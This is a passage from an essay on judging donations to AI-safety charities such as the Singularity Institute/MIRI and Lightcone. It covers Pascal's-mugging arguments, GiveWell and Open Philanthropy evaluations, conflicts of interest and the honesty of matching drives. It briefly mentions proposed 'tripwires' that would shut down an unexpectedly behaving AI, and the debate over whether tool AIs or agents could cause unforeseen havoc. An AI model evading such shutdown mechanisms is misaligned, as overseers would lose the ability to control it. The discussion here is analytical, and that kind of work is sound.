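Supporters of the Singularity Institute did argue that even a tiny chance of averting catastrophe was a reason to give. In 2011 Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog that numerous people had told him charities working to prevent extinction must be best at "any imaginable probability of success". In 2012 he wrote that the institute's supporters commonly said its goal justified a donation even if its arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like. A 2011 LessWrong post, *People neglect small probability events*, attributed doubts about the institute to a general aversion to unlikely options. It said that nobody had refuted arguments of this kind and that people could reject them only on a strong gut feeling.

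The institute's own staff rejected the argument. When Karnofsky told them in the February 2011 interview that he regarded it as a Pascal's mugging, they agreed and said, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." Karnofsky repeated in his 2012 critique that the institute's most prominent people rejected the argument. This is some evidence of their view, since he was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

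Yudkowsky's statements are consistent with this. In a 2013 exchange about Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar, Yudkowsky, in *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, promised before watching her talk to disown it if it gave safe AI no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. He said he didn't take on long-term projects at such odds. Then he watched it and found four probabilities on a slide:

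- 80 per cent that someone eventually builds advanced AI;
- 80 per cent that it kills everyone if it has no safeguards;
- 40 per cent that people manage to build the safeguards;
- 30 per cent that current work is the reason they manage.

These multiply to between 7 and 8 per cent, and the slide gave 7. On the slide, this was the chance that current work would save the world, though The New Atlantis had reported it as the risk from AI. Yudkowsky compared it to the odds people accept when they start internet companies. He also thought that 7 billion lives far understated the stakes, because it left out the future galaxies. So he accepted the most extreme form of the first premise but refused to rely on a tiny probability.

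He added that in any large project that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar gets only a very small share of the credit. He thought giving became Pascal's wager only if the whole project had a tiny chance of success. His critic replied that a donor would need to be 30 per cent confident of having picked the one organisation whose funding decides whether everyone lives, and asked what donor could be that sure.

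Bostrom's 2013 paper came closer to making this argument than the institute's staff did. He also considered a far larger future than the one in his cautious estimate, and gave it only a 1 per cent chance of being possible. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth more than a billion lives. He was ranking global priorities, not asking for donations, but a supporter could easily use his calculation to ask for them. Slate Star Codex maintained in 2015 that the AI risk movement didn't depend on such reasoning or use it very often. That is a fair description of the institute's leaders, but less accurate for the people who kept writing to Karnofsky.

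The cryptographer Nick Szabo made the harshest version of the charge in July 2012, when he warned against "Pascal's scams". *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams* (2012) quotes him defining these as movements or belief systems that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. The definition doesn't require dishonesty. He argued that low probabilities in real life almost always reflect poor evidence, unlike the known odds of a lottery. He confirmed that he meant people who expected a technological singularity, including the economist Robin Hanson.

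LessWrong readers protested that the institute argued from probable dangers and had explicitly rejected Pascalian reasons. One person answered that, if so, the institute had a serious public relations problem. Another accepted for the sake of argument that the danger was real, but said that a donation helps only if the institute succeeds where everyone else would have failed. A defender replied that nobody else was trying. The critic answered that this should make the whole enterprise look less worthwhile.

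### When extinction is the expected outcome

A donor who agrees with MIRI's managers that the danger is not remote still has reason to doubt that a donation would reduce it. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, illustrates this with a story in which God will toss a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. Although the chance of hell is 50 per cent, this is a Pascal's mugging because the stranger almost certainly has no influence over the coin.

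Thornley thinks people who work on AI safety are in a much better position. He writes that the outcome is still open and that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. That makes some influence plausible, but it doesn't show that it would be large or good. When a commenter raised the risk of doing harm, Thornley agreed that the calculation should include it.

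A very high estimate of the danger can weaken an appeal for donations. Work to prevent extinction may make the most difference when the chance of survival is near even, just as one vote is most likely to decide a close election. If a given amount of work always improves the odds of survival by the same small proportion, its effect on the probability p is proportional to p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 when survival is an even bet and about 0.02 when the chance of survival is 2 per cent, so in the second case the same work adds about one-thirteenth as much to the chance of survival. The model is crude, and a group may know of a neglected approach that does much better. But donors who hear that almost nothing can prevent extinction have a reason to ask why the group seeking their money could do so.

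Even counting only people alive today, MIRI's 2026 budget would need only a 1 in 3 million to 1 in 6 million chance of preventing extinction to be as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. But Matthews's complaint about the zeros applies here too, because nobody can measure the chance that one campaign group brings about a worldwide halt. Karnofsky's condition in 2011 was that the institute first show basic credibility and a workable approach, and a donor can at least look for evidence of those.

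## How donors have judged the organisations that ask

Karnofsky looked for that evidence at the Singularity Institute between 2010 and 2012, published what he found, and advised donors not to give to it. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the danger from AI, and the foundation he ran had begun to fund the same organisation. The foundation's staff still doubted the value of the organisation's research.

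### GiveWell looks at the institute

In GiveWell's short blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky called the risks from AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed at the subject. He still didn't think the institute was a strong choice for donors. All he knew about it came from two blogs and a conversation with its president, Michael Vassar, so he promised to learn more.

In the comments he explained that the usual arguments for giving bothered him because they would have sounded just as good whatever the facts about a charity's plans and staff. He also preferred projects with visible results in the short or medium term, since the people running them would learn sooner if they were wrong. Nick Beckstead, who later co-wrote the paper on tiny probabilities and enormous values, argued with him and found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could lower the chance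 of extinction by one in a billion. Six years later, Beckstead led Open Philanthropy's investigation of the institute.

In the February 2011 interview, the institute's staff had no immediate plans for using more money, so Karnofsky asked whether he should tell its existing donors to keep giving or stop. He saw few achievements he would call "impressive", meaning things that many people attempt and few manage. He suggested that a team with rare insight into AI ought to be able to produce a better speech recognition or translation program, which would earn money and show outsiders that the insight was real.

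The staff answered that publishing anything useful for building advanced AI might cause the disaster they wanted to prevent. They also said they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had given up on a new programming language when he decided it was the wrong problem. The worry about publishing was reasonable if their view of AI was right, but it would leave outsiders little to check, however good the work was.

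Karnofsky then talked to Tallinn, the donor whose support had impressed him most. In Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that their value was hard to assess so long before anyone might need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky posted his full critique on LessWrong in May 2012 because he thought everyone interested would see it there. He began with the institute's plan to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals agree with what humans want. He thought the plan itself was dangerous. Even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the researchers' argument that an immensely powerful AI was safe, he put the chance of catastrophe from switching it on above 90 per cent, since complex plans,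 in his view, usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. An agent, by contrast, acts on its own conclusions. He expected even very advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and he found practically nothing about this possibility in the institute's publications.

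His third objection was that the institute's scenario required a sudden jump to superhuman AI. If progress came in smaller steps, people would have much better tools by the time they faced the problem, and the early theory would be useless. He concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect on extinction risk, and that if it had one, it would raise the risk.

The rest of the critique was about whether the group was worth supporting, and a donor could follow most of it without knowing anything about AI. Supporters had pointed Karnofsky to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers. He could find no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views, and when he heard them speak, they seemed to disagree with it. He also saw few goals in the institute's recent strategic plan that anyone could hold the staff to, apart from basic ones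 such as designing a new website.

Staff and supporters also seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people. Karnofsky wanted evidence of this, such as successful companies, prestigious prizes or clear innovations. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he thought they did not show that Yudkowsky was rational, just as good essays about basketball would not show that their writer could play.

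In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the institute, or 22 per cent of its $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky considered the theft a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public account of what had happened.

He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor can recommend gifts to charities later. He thought this would serve the institute's mission better than a donation. Losing income would give the institute a reason to improve, and if it didn't improve, the money would be available for a better group. He didn't want to take this to the extreme, because he thought there was a stronger case for giving the institute some money than for giving it as much as it had.

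Withholding money works as an incentive only if the charity knows why donors are withholding it. If Ruth quietly keeps her $100, the director of her nonprofit will probably never notice. Karnofsky's advice made more sense for the institute's donors as a group, since he had just explained to its managers at length what they needed to change.

### What the institute conceded

Luke Muehlhauser, who had been the institute's executive director for less than a year, read a draft. He told Karnofsky that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about how the institute had been run, and that the rest were incorrect but the institute had not answered them clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour.

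Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it lacked impressive endorsements, which he said it had not tried very hard to get. He thought its staff were more rational than most people but that they, himself included, had often overestimated how rational they were. He said Karnofsky was right to be concerned about the theft. By then the institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people checked them regularly. It was also handing its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

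Muehlhauser defended the time staff had spent on blogs and conferences. He thought a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a movement to get either. He also rejected the advice to withhold money, writing that the institute was improving quickly, that further improvements would cost money, and that reforming an existing group would be easier than starting a new one. If somebody started a better group that was equally flexible, he thought the institute should probably close and try to pass on its donors and best people.

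In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) thanked Karnofsky for his "rare gift" of a detailed and helpful critique, and answered only the objection about tool AI. He argued that a tool could also cause havoc in ways its designers hadn't foreseen, and that the world needed experts on the safety of both tools and agents. Muehlhauser added that if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might still build an agent.

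The two men disagreed in public about what donations had done for the institute. Yudkowsky wrote that it could not have improved without more funding than it used to have. Muehlhauser doubted this and listed several improvements that had cost very little. When he first telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped could run it hadn't succeeded. Donations had kept it going until it found Muehlhauser. Both accounts can be true. Donors had kept a badly run organisation going long enough to reform, but most of the reforms did not require more money.

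Karnofsky appreciated the replies but still did not recommend the institute. Muehlhauser had argued that the institute was not committed to one design for a safe AI and would work on whatever reduced the danger. Karnofsky accepted that this weakened some of his objections. But he thought donors needed more confidence in the staff of a group with such a broad mission, because there were fewer specific results to judge them by.

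### Karnofsky changes his mind

By January 2014, Karnofsky was investigating a range of global catastrophes as possible causes for donors. In a recorded conversation, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed how much it mattered whether a disaster would kill everyone. Karnofsky thought any disaster of unprecedented size might permanently end human progress, and that separating the ones that could cause extinction from the rest was too speculative. He still thought existential risks had very low probabilities.

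His view of AI changed over the next two years. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once regarded the lack of expert endorsements as the most important fact about the institute. He had assumed that the real experts knew of strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked on AI, he got the impression that their colleagues mostly had no particular rebuttal, and were either uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious.

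Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made much the same case as the institute. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it received a lot of favourable attention. The criticisms he saw did not convince him, and none of the researchers made the argument about tools and agents that he had made. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and came to think that it might make agents much easier to build than tools. He concluded that there was no established field of experts on the danger from AI, and that there was nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of the institute's staff.

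Endorsements had therefore been a poor test of whether the danger was real. Karnofsky didn't think he had been unreasonable, though, and Muehlhauser agreed that most of his complaints about the organisation had been correct. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that it had since improved its operations, particularly its focus. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said he had gone from a sceptic of funding work on AI risk to an advocate of it.

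### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $500,000, to the institute, which was by then called MIRI. Before making the grant, it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including Amodei, and eight outside academics reviewed the work between them. Daniel Dewey, who was in charge of AI grants, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

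With one exception, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the five results together to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They thought this kind of research was especially unlikely to help if advanced AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work. MIRI may well have been right, in which case donors could learn little about its progress from the reviews.

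Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but decided on a smaller grant. It still gave something because its staff were unsure of their judgement and because MIRI had been writing about how to give AI the right goals since 2001, when few others were. They also wanted to compensate MIRI for the time it had spent on the review. They warned that they were unlikely to keep renewing the grant for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

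| Awarded | Amount | Period | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Early work on the problem and a chance that the research was better than it looked, despite "strong reservations" |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One very positive outside review |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Not stated | Stipends for programmers moving into safety work |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Much the same case as before, with a committee setting the amount |
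| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Much the same case as before, with a committee setting the amount |

These grants add up to about $14.8 million. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, the 2018 grant was meant to make it easier for people to leave their jobs and work on safety full-time. The 2017 increase came after a highly regarded machine learning researcher praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research on balance, but thought it now had a better-supported chance of being extremely valuable.

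Open Philanthropy's published reasons for its grants to MIRI became shorter as the grants became larger. For the 2019 and 2020 grants, it mostly referred readers to its earlier explanations. MIRI (2020) expected the 2020 grant, together with what remained of the 2019 grant, to cover roughly 60 per cent of its budget for two years.

MIRI later judged that its research had gone far too slowly, which suggests that the doubts of 2016 were sound. But Open Philanthropy had said from the beginning that it was also paying for other things, including MIRI's influence on others in the field.

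### How donors check now

A small donor in 2026 can copy the decisions of large ones. The SFF publishes the results of its grant rounds and lists groups it thinks could use more money, although it doesn't make recommendations to individual donors. Assessors in such rounds can ask applicants for information that the public never sees.

Foundations may know less about the organisations they fund than individual donors suppose. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, last updated in 2019, describes how the foundation set the size of its later grants to MIRI. A committee of staff and outside advisers read material from several organisations, discussed it and voted on how to divide a fixed budget, and each grant was the average of their votes. The foundation admitted that it was not vetting these organisations as much as it would ideally like, and that individual donors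 sometimes seemed to think its investigations had gone deeper than they had. It disbanded the committee in 2022.

Other donors publish their own reasoning, and the main advantage is that readers can dispute it. In 2025 Dickens reviewed AI policy groups himself because he trusted no grantmaker enough to decide for him, though he didn't consider himself qualified. He had come to believe that a large minority of people in AI safety were predictably making things worse. Even so, he depended on grantmakers for some information. When Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous abilities of AI systems to policymakers, did not answer his emails about its finances, he treated its presence on the SFF's list as a sign that it could use more money. He also counted it in MIRI's favour that he had liked the organisation for ten years.

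Tax filings are better for checking an organisation's honesty and finances. Most American charities above a minimum size must file a public Form 990 each year, which gives their income, spending, reserves and senior staff pay. They must also report on it any significant diversion of assets they discovered during the year, which would include a theft like the one in 2009. The forms often appear long after the events they describe. General charity guides such as Charity Navigator draw heavily on these filings, so a good rating may show that a group handles money properly, but it is little help in judging whether the group's work lowers the risk of extinction.

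### When success is a disaster that does not happen

A malaria charity can compare villages that received nets with villages that did not, but organisations working to prevent extinction have no similar comparison to make. Donors would learn very little even by waiting to see whether the disaster happens.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if a project is useless and 9 per cent if it works, and a donor thinks either equally likely. If humanity survives, the probability that the project worked becomes

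0.5 × 0.91 ÷ (0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.503

The donor's confidence has risen from 50 per cent to 50.3 per cent. That is little to learn from decades of waiting, even though a project that removed a whole percentage point of risk would be a colossal success by the standards of Salamon's estimate. If the disaster happened, the figure would fall to about 47 per cent, but nobody would survive to calculate it.

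Donors therefore have to judge intermediate results, such as whether a group finishes what it promised, whether competent critics find its research useful, or whether it helps pass a law that would otherwise have failed. All of these can mislead. A research group can publish many good papers on a problem that turns out not to matter, and a lobbying group can take credit for a law that had enough votes anyway. These checks are more useful for identifying a group that does nothing than for finding the one that does the most good.

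Karnofsky put less weight on quick feedback after he studied the history of philanthropy and science. He found more cases than he had expected of people achieving a great deal by reasoning carefully about a distant goal. He allowed for people remembering successes better than failures, though the failures are hard to count. He still thought that many effective altruists cared too little about feedback.

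### When evaluators and applicants know one another

Few people can assess this work, and many of them have worked together. Amodei, Beckstead and Tuna read Karnofsky's 2012 critique before he posted it. Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 for a research job at GiveWell. Christiano, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, had collaborated with its researchers and tended to be the most optimistic about the work. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for results mainly from newer staff, partly to avoid judging work he had contributed to. It also suggested an innocent reason for his optimism, that he had thought about the subject longest and might understand it best.

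The overlap was closer in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The centre said in *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that Beckstead, who had investigated the grant, was also one of its trustees.

The centre disclosed this in the same month that Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily, and that the foundation removed most of the old ones from its website. Grant investigators still had to disclose relevant relationships internally. According to a policy summary online in 2025, they had to list close friends, romantic partners, former employers and others who might pose a conflict. The foundation's lawyers could then require an independent reviewer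 or take the investigator off the grant.

These rules may work well, but a small donor can't tell, because the lists are private. Critics within effective altruism have objected that the same people are too often involved with both the funder and the recipient of a large grant, when they could advise on it and leave the decision to someone with no stake. Others answer that a board seat doesn't prove bias, and that the concern should be whether a particular person has a reason to favour the applicant. Excluding everyone who knows the applicants would exclude many of the people who understand the work, which is a good reason to ask for their advice but a weaker reason to let them decide.

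Close connections also make endorsements harder to count. In 2020 MIRI thanked Open Philanthropy, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Long-Term Future Fund for their support. Delo's $1.46 million was part of Open Philanthropy's grant, under a partnership to support that foundation's choices, so a donor who counted four separate endorsements would have counted too many. When the partnership ended, other funders covered his share and MIRI received the same amount.

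## Deadlines, targets and matching funds in fundraising drives

MIRI lost no money when Delo's partnership ended, but people who give $50 can rarely find out whether someone else would have covered their gift. This question comes up most often in fundraising drives, when a charity asks all its supporters for money within a few weeks. Most drives have a target and a deadline, and many have a matching grant from a large donor. Donors may learn something useful from these, such as how soon the charity will run out of money, or they may just feel hurried.

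### The Summer Singularity Challenge

In the summer of 2011, about twenty backers of the Singularity Institute offered to match other people's donations dollar for dollar until 31 August, up to $125,000. If the drive succeeded, it would raise $250,000, about half the institute's annual running costs. The institute had held a matched drive of the same size in 2010. The backers included Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, and "Clippy", a LessWrong user who posed as an AI that wanted only to make paperclips. The Singularity Institute's *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) presented the drive as a chance to "double your impact" and listed recent achievements and plans above a plea to donate.

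Some readers announced their gifts in the comments. One gave $5,100, the entire balance of a bank account, and promised to find more. Another gave £300, a tenth of the pay from a summer internship. Other readers praised them, although one said they would usually discourage people from giving away all their savings and had been reassured only by the donor's explanation. Another pointed out that people who spend a little more on themselves might recover from work faster, earn more and give more in the end. Readers who gave nothing could stay silent, so any social pressure came more from praise for donors than from criticism of those who refused.

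One commenter remembered a similar drive not long before and expected more. This person thought the institute was creating an artificial sense of urgency with phrases like "Donate now", and said it set off "dark arts alarm bells", but donated anyway. On LessWrong, "dark arts" means persuasion that exploits flaws in people's reasoning. Someone else found it absurd that people on the site would apply the term to "perfectly ordinary charity fundraising techniques" while readers of the next article lamented the poor public image of freezing severed heads.

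The techniques were ordinary, but they could still mislead donors. The urgency was artificial if the backers were going to give their $125,000 regardless of what others gave by 31 August. Otherwise, the deadline was real, at least for the matching money.

Another commenter asked what the backers, many of them regular donors, would do with the money if the challenge wasn't met, and whether they had signed a binding agreement to spend it on a giant party. One backer, Guy Srinivasan, replied that this was more or less his plan for his own $1,100. If other donors met only 80 per cent of the challenge, he would give 80 per cent of his money and spend the rest on a party he wouldn't otherwise have held, and he offered to post pictures. His share was less than 1 per cent of the match, so donors still didn't know what would happen to the other $123,900 if the challenge fell short.

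Small gifts were also useful for a reason unrelated to the match. An American public charity has to get a minimum share of its support from the public, and anything one person gives above 2 per cent of the charity's total doesn't count towards that share. A reader quoted the institute as saying it was running short of public support, which is easy to believe, since Thiel had recently provided between a third and a half of its income. A $100 gift could therefore help the institute keep accepting money from its richest donors.

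### What a match adds to a $1,000 gift

Suppose Ruth gives $1,000 to an AI safety nonprofit during a drive, and a richer donor adds another $1,000. The nonprofit can truthfully say it received $2,000. How much of that Ruth caused depends on what the richer donor would have done without her gift.

| What the matcher would otherwise have done | Extra money for Ruth's nonprofit | Effect on other charities |
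|---|---|---|
| Given to the nonprofit anyway | $1,000 | None |
| Given to another charity | $2,000 | $1,000 less |
| Kept the money | $2,000 | None |

Most matches also have a cap. If other people's gifts would have used up the whole match, Ruth's gift brings in no matching money, however sincere the offer was. The full value of a gift of $1,000, measured in dollars to her nonprofit, is

$1,000 × [1 + m × q × (1 − a)]

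Here m is the match rate, which is 1 for a dollar-for-dollar match, and q is the chance that her gift brings in matching money that other gifts wouldn't have brought in. The last term, a, is the good the matcher's money would have done otherwise, as a share of the good it does at Ruth's nonprofit.

If q is 1 and the matcher would otherwise have kept the money for something of no wider value, a is 0 and Ruth's gift is worth $2,000. If the matcher would have given to the nonprofit anyway, a is 1 and the gift is worth $1,000. If the money would have gone to a charity half as good as the nonprofit, the gift is worth $1,500. If it would have gone to a charity twice as good, the gift is worth nothing, because diverting the matcher's money does as much harm as the two donations do good.

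### Whether matching offers mislead

In 2011, several people were planning six-figure gifts to GiveWell's top charities and would almost certainly have agreed to call them matching funds. In GiveWell's *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving*, Karnofsky explained that GiveWell decided not to ask them because it "would feel dishonest". They were going to give the money anyway, so other people's donations would not have brought in any more from them. He called this illusory matching and guessed that it was the norm.

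Karnofsky accepted that some matches are real. A funder might give $100,000 towards a $1 million project only if other people provide the remaining $900,000, because the project would be useless half-finished. Such a match is hard to advertise, since every $9 from the public brings in only $1. A donor might also withhold money to influence where other people give. He thought that responding to this kind of offer would encourage large donors to attach conditions to gifts they would otherwise have made freely. He advised people to choose the best charity they could find and ignore matches.

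Srinivasan also commented there, admitting that his party plan felt somewhat like extortion, and Karnofsky agreed. He argued that if enough donors refused to be influenced, people like Srinivasan would have no reason to threaten to waste their money and would simply donate it. This is awkward for anyone who wants to run an honest matching drive, because a fully real match needs a rich supporter who is willing to withhold the money from the charity.

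Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, made a similar complaint in the forum discussion *Is donation-matching deceptive?* (2024). He wrote that matching drives tend to be dishonest because they overstate how much the matching money depends on other donors. He referred readers to an older essay by Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, who had argued that even a real match exaggerates what each donor achieves. If one person offers a dollar to match another's dollar, both may believe they caused the charity to receive $2, so together they take credit for $4.

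That arithmetic is less damaging than it looks. If neither donor would have given without the other, both are right about their own effect, but it is a mistake to add the two effects together. Similarly, when it takes two people to carry a piano upstairs, each can truthfully say that it wouldn't have got there without them.

In Hoffman's other, more troubling example, two donors each plan to give $1 to a charity that does 3 units of good per dollar, for a total of 6. A second charity, which does only 2 units per dollar, persuades one of them to offer a match. The other donor switches to the second charity to have the gift doubled, and the total falls to 4. This is most likely to happen among people who have already decided to give and are choosing where, which describes many effective altruists. Hoffman thought matching made more sense when it persuaded people to give money they would otherwise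 have spent on themselves.

He also objected that a useless charity can advertise a match as easily as a good charity can. Vipul Naik, a commenter on GiveWell's post, argued that small donors benefit from the checking that a large donor has already done. This is sometimes true, but a large donor can show the same confidence in a charity by giving unconditionally.

Other people defend matching as a harmless way to give together. According to *Participating in Donation Matching*, most people don't care whether the money would have come anyway and are excited to make donating social. This defense requires matchers to answer honestly if someone asks. That seems reasonable among friends or colleagues. But a charity that publicly promises to double a stranger's impact has already claimed that the matching money depends on the stranger's donation, and most strangers won't ask whether it does.

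Matches can also be partly real. One reader of GiveWell's post, who regularly set up matching challenges, told Karnofsky that their success had always led him to give more than he had first planned. GiveWell began offering matching in about 2020, mainly for first-time donors. It asked the matching donors to confirm that they would not otherwise have given the money, looked at their giving history and promised to return whatever other donors didn't match. The husband of one of its board members still criticised the matching because GiveWell largely took the matchers' word for what they would have done.

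### MIRI's 2015 drive

MIRI held its summer 2015 drive without a match. Soares (2015), its executive director at the time, explained that the large donors who would normally provide matching funds were giving to the drive directly. So at least some of them were willing to give without a match, which raises doubts about how much the earlier matches depended on small donors.

The drive raised $631,957 from 263 people, an average of about $2,400, and was MIRI's biggest up to then. This doesn't show that a match would have been useless, because AI safety had attracted far more attention that year and the total included the large donors' gifts.

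Instead of a single target, Soares gave five, and described what MIRI would do at each:

- $250,000 to keep a year's money in reserve and hire one to three more researchers;
- $500,000 to expand to ten core researchers within a year;
- $1.5 million to recruit top mathematicians from around the world;
- $3 million to strengthen basic operations and branch out into conferences and other projects;
- $6 million to start a second research team with a different approach.

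The total passed the second target but fell well short of the third. Hoffman later praised MIRI for setting targets this way in that year's winter drive, because donors could see what more money would pay for and check afterwards whether MIRI had done it. Soares still tried to hurry donors, writing that time was "of the essence" and that he expected donations to go much further then than several years later.

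MIRI used matching again in 2017. That December, MIRI (2017) reported that it had reached its $300,000 cap in a $2 million matching challenge.

### MIRI's 2025 drive

By late 2025, MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves if it raised nothing more. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, and it wanted two years of spending in reserve, or $16 million. It therefore set a fundraising target of $6 million. The SFF had promised to match the first $1.6 million, so donors would have to give the other $4.4 million by midnight on 31 December.

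The target depended heavily on MIRI's choice of a two-year reserve. At $8 million a year, MIRI already had enough for 15 months. In 2015 it had planned around a 12-month reserve, and by that standard it had no gap. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), another research nonprofit, was also aiming for 12 months when it asked for $400,000. MIRI wanted the longer reserve so that it could hire people and start long projects with more confidence. That was a sensible reason, but MIRI would not have closed if donors had missed the deadline.

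The drive began slowly, and at one point in December donors had given only about $273,000. One supporter calculated that donations would reach $368,000 by the deadline at that rate, worried that MIRI would lose most of the matching grant, and gave about $1,000. But 71 per cent of the money arrived in the last week. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people gave $1,802,437, including $582,427 on the final day. With the full $1.6 million from the SFF, the total was about $3.4 million, which was 57 per cent of the target but still made the drive the largest in MIRI's history.

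In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the target, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. These two gifts totaled about seven times what everyone else had given before the deadline, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

The SFF's match was real in that MIRI would receive the $1.6 million only if donors matched it. A part-time employee of the fund said that any unmatched money would go back to Tallinn. He might have kept some of it, but he gives away tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly to work on AI, so much of it would probably have gone to other groups eventually. The grant therefore best fits the case in which the matcher would have given elsewhere. Donors had little reason to help MIRI get the match unless they thought it much better than those other groups.

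The same employee guessed that MIRI would have received less if it had asked for an ordinary grant, "but not a lot less". If so, MIRI could have had most of the money without conditions, but the fund made it depend on other donors, which is what Karnofsky had warned about. The fund aimed both to diversify its applicants' funding and to rely partly on other people's judgement of which groups deserved money.

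The cap also mattered. Donors ended up about $202,000 above the $1.6 million that the fund would match, so removing any single $1,000 gift would have left the match unchanged. Nobody could have known this in mid-December. Suppose a donor then saw a 50 per cent chance that the drive would fall short of the cap, and thought Tallinn's money would do 80 per cent as much good elsewhere. A $1,000 gift was then worth

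$1,000 × [1 + 1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.8)] = $1,100

That is a small bonus for a match that sounds as if it doubles the gift. The anonymous donor may have made it even smaller. If that donor would have filled whatever gap remained in January, the money raised in December mainly saved the donor money and left MIRI with little more than it would have had anyway.

### When the charity may really close

Lightcone Infrastructure had less than a month's money in the bank when it appealed for donations in December 2025. It needed about $2 million to continue its work through 2026 and hoped for $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million, Habryka expected to shut the organisation down and sell Lighthaven, its conference campus in Berkeley, though he promised to find a home for LessWrong's contents.

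Lightcone's appeal a year earlier had also been for $3 million, because it had put off a $1 million annual interest payment on the campus and now had two to make. That drive raised just over $2 million, but donations over the whole following year came to about $3.1 million, enough to cover both payments. Donors in 2025 might reasonably have wondered how firm the new threshold was. To judge whether a threat of closure is serious, donors need to know what would happen close to the threshold, and Habryka did explain this. With $1.4 million, Lightcone would borrow against a neighbouring property, which would cost it about $70,000 a year in interest and some lost income.

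The appeal was nearly 15,000 words long, and Habryka included a review by a critic who told people not to give. He also argued that people who benefit from Lightcone's work should donate back to it, and offered T-shirts for gifts above $1,000, plaques above $2,000 and a named room or other structure above $20,000. The appeal could easily make a regular LessWrong reader feel some obligation, although those who didn't give would lose little more than these rewards unless the site closed.

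The SFF was matching gifts to Lightcone too, but at only 12.5 per cent, on up to $2.6 million in donations. A $1,000 gift would bring in at most another $125. Habryka had called matching drives generally dishonest 18 months before, but a match this small leaves much less room to exaggerate. By August 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure had raised $1,458,355 from 69 supporters on one donation platform, an average of about $21,000. That alone was just above the level at which Habryka had expected to close.

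AI Safety Camp, which helps people begin research in the field, had an SFF match that ran until 31 March 2026, with up to $50,000 still available. Donors had to email a receipt and let the fund contact them to confirm that their gifts qualified. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asked for $3.9 million to expand its research on the transition to superintelligent AI, and told donors that it already had enough for its basic budget until mid-December 2026.

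### How well matching works

Fundraisers have long believed that matching offers persuade people to give, and that more generous offers persuade more people. Karlan and List tested both beliefs in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), working with a liberal American civil liberties nonprofit. In August 2005 the nonprofit wrote to 50,083 previous donors. The economists randomly chose 33,396 of them to receive a letter with a matching offer, while the other 16,687 received the same letter without one.

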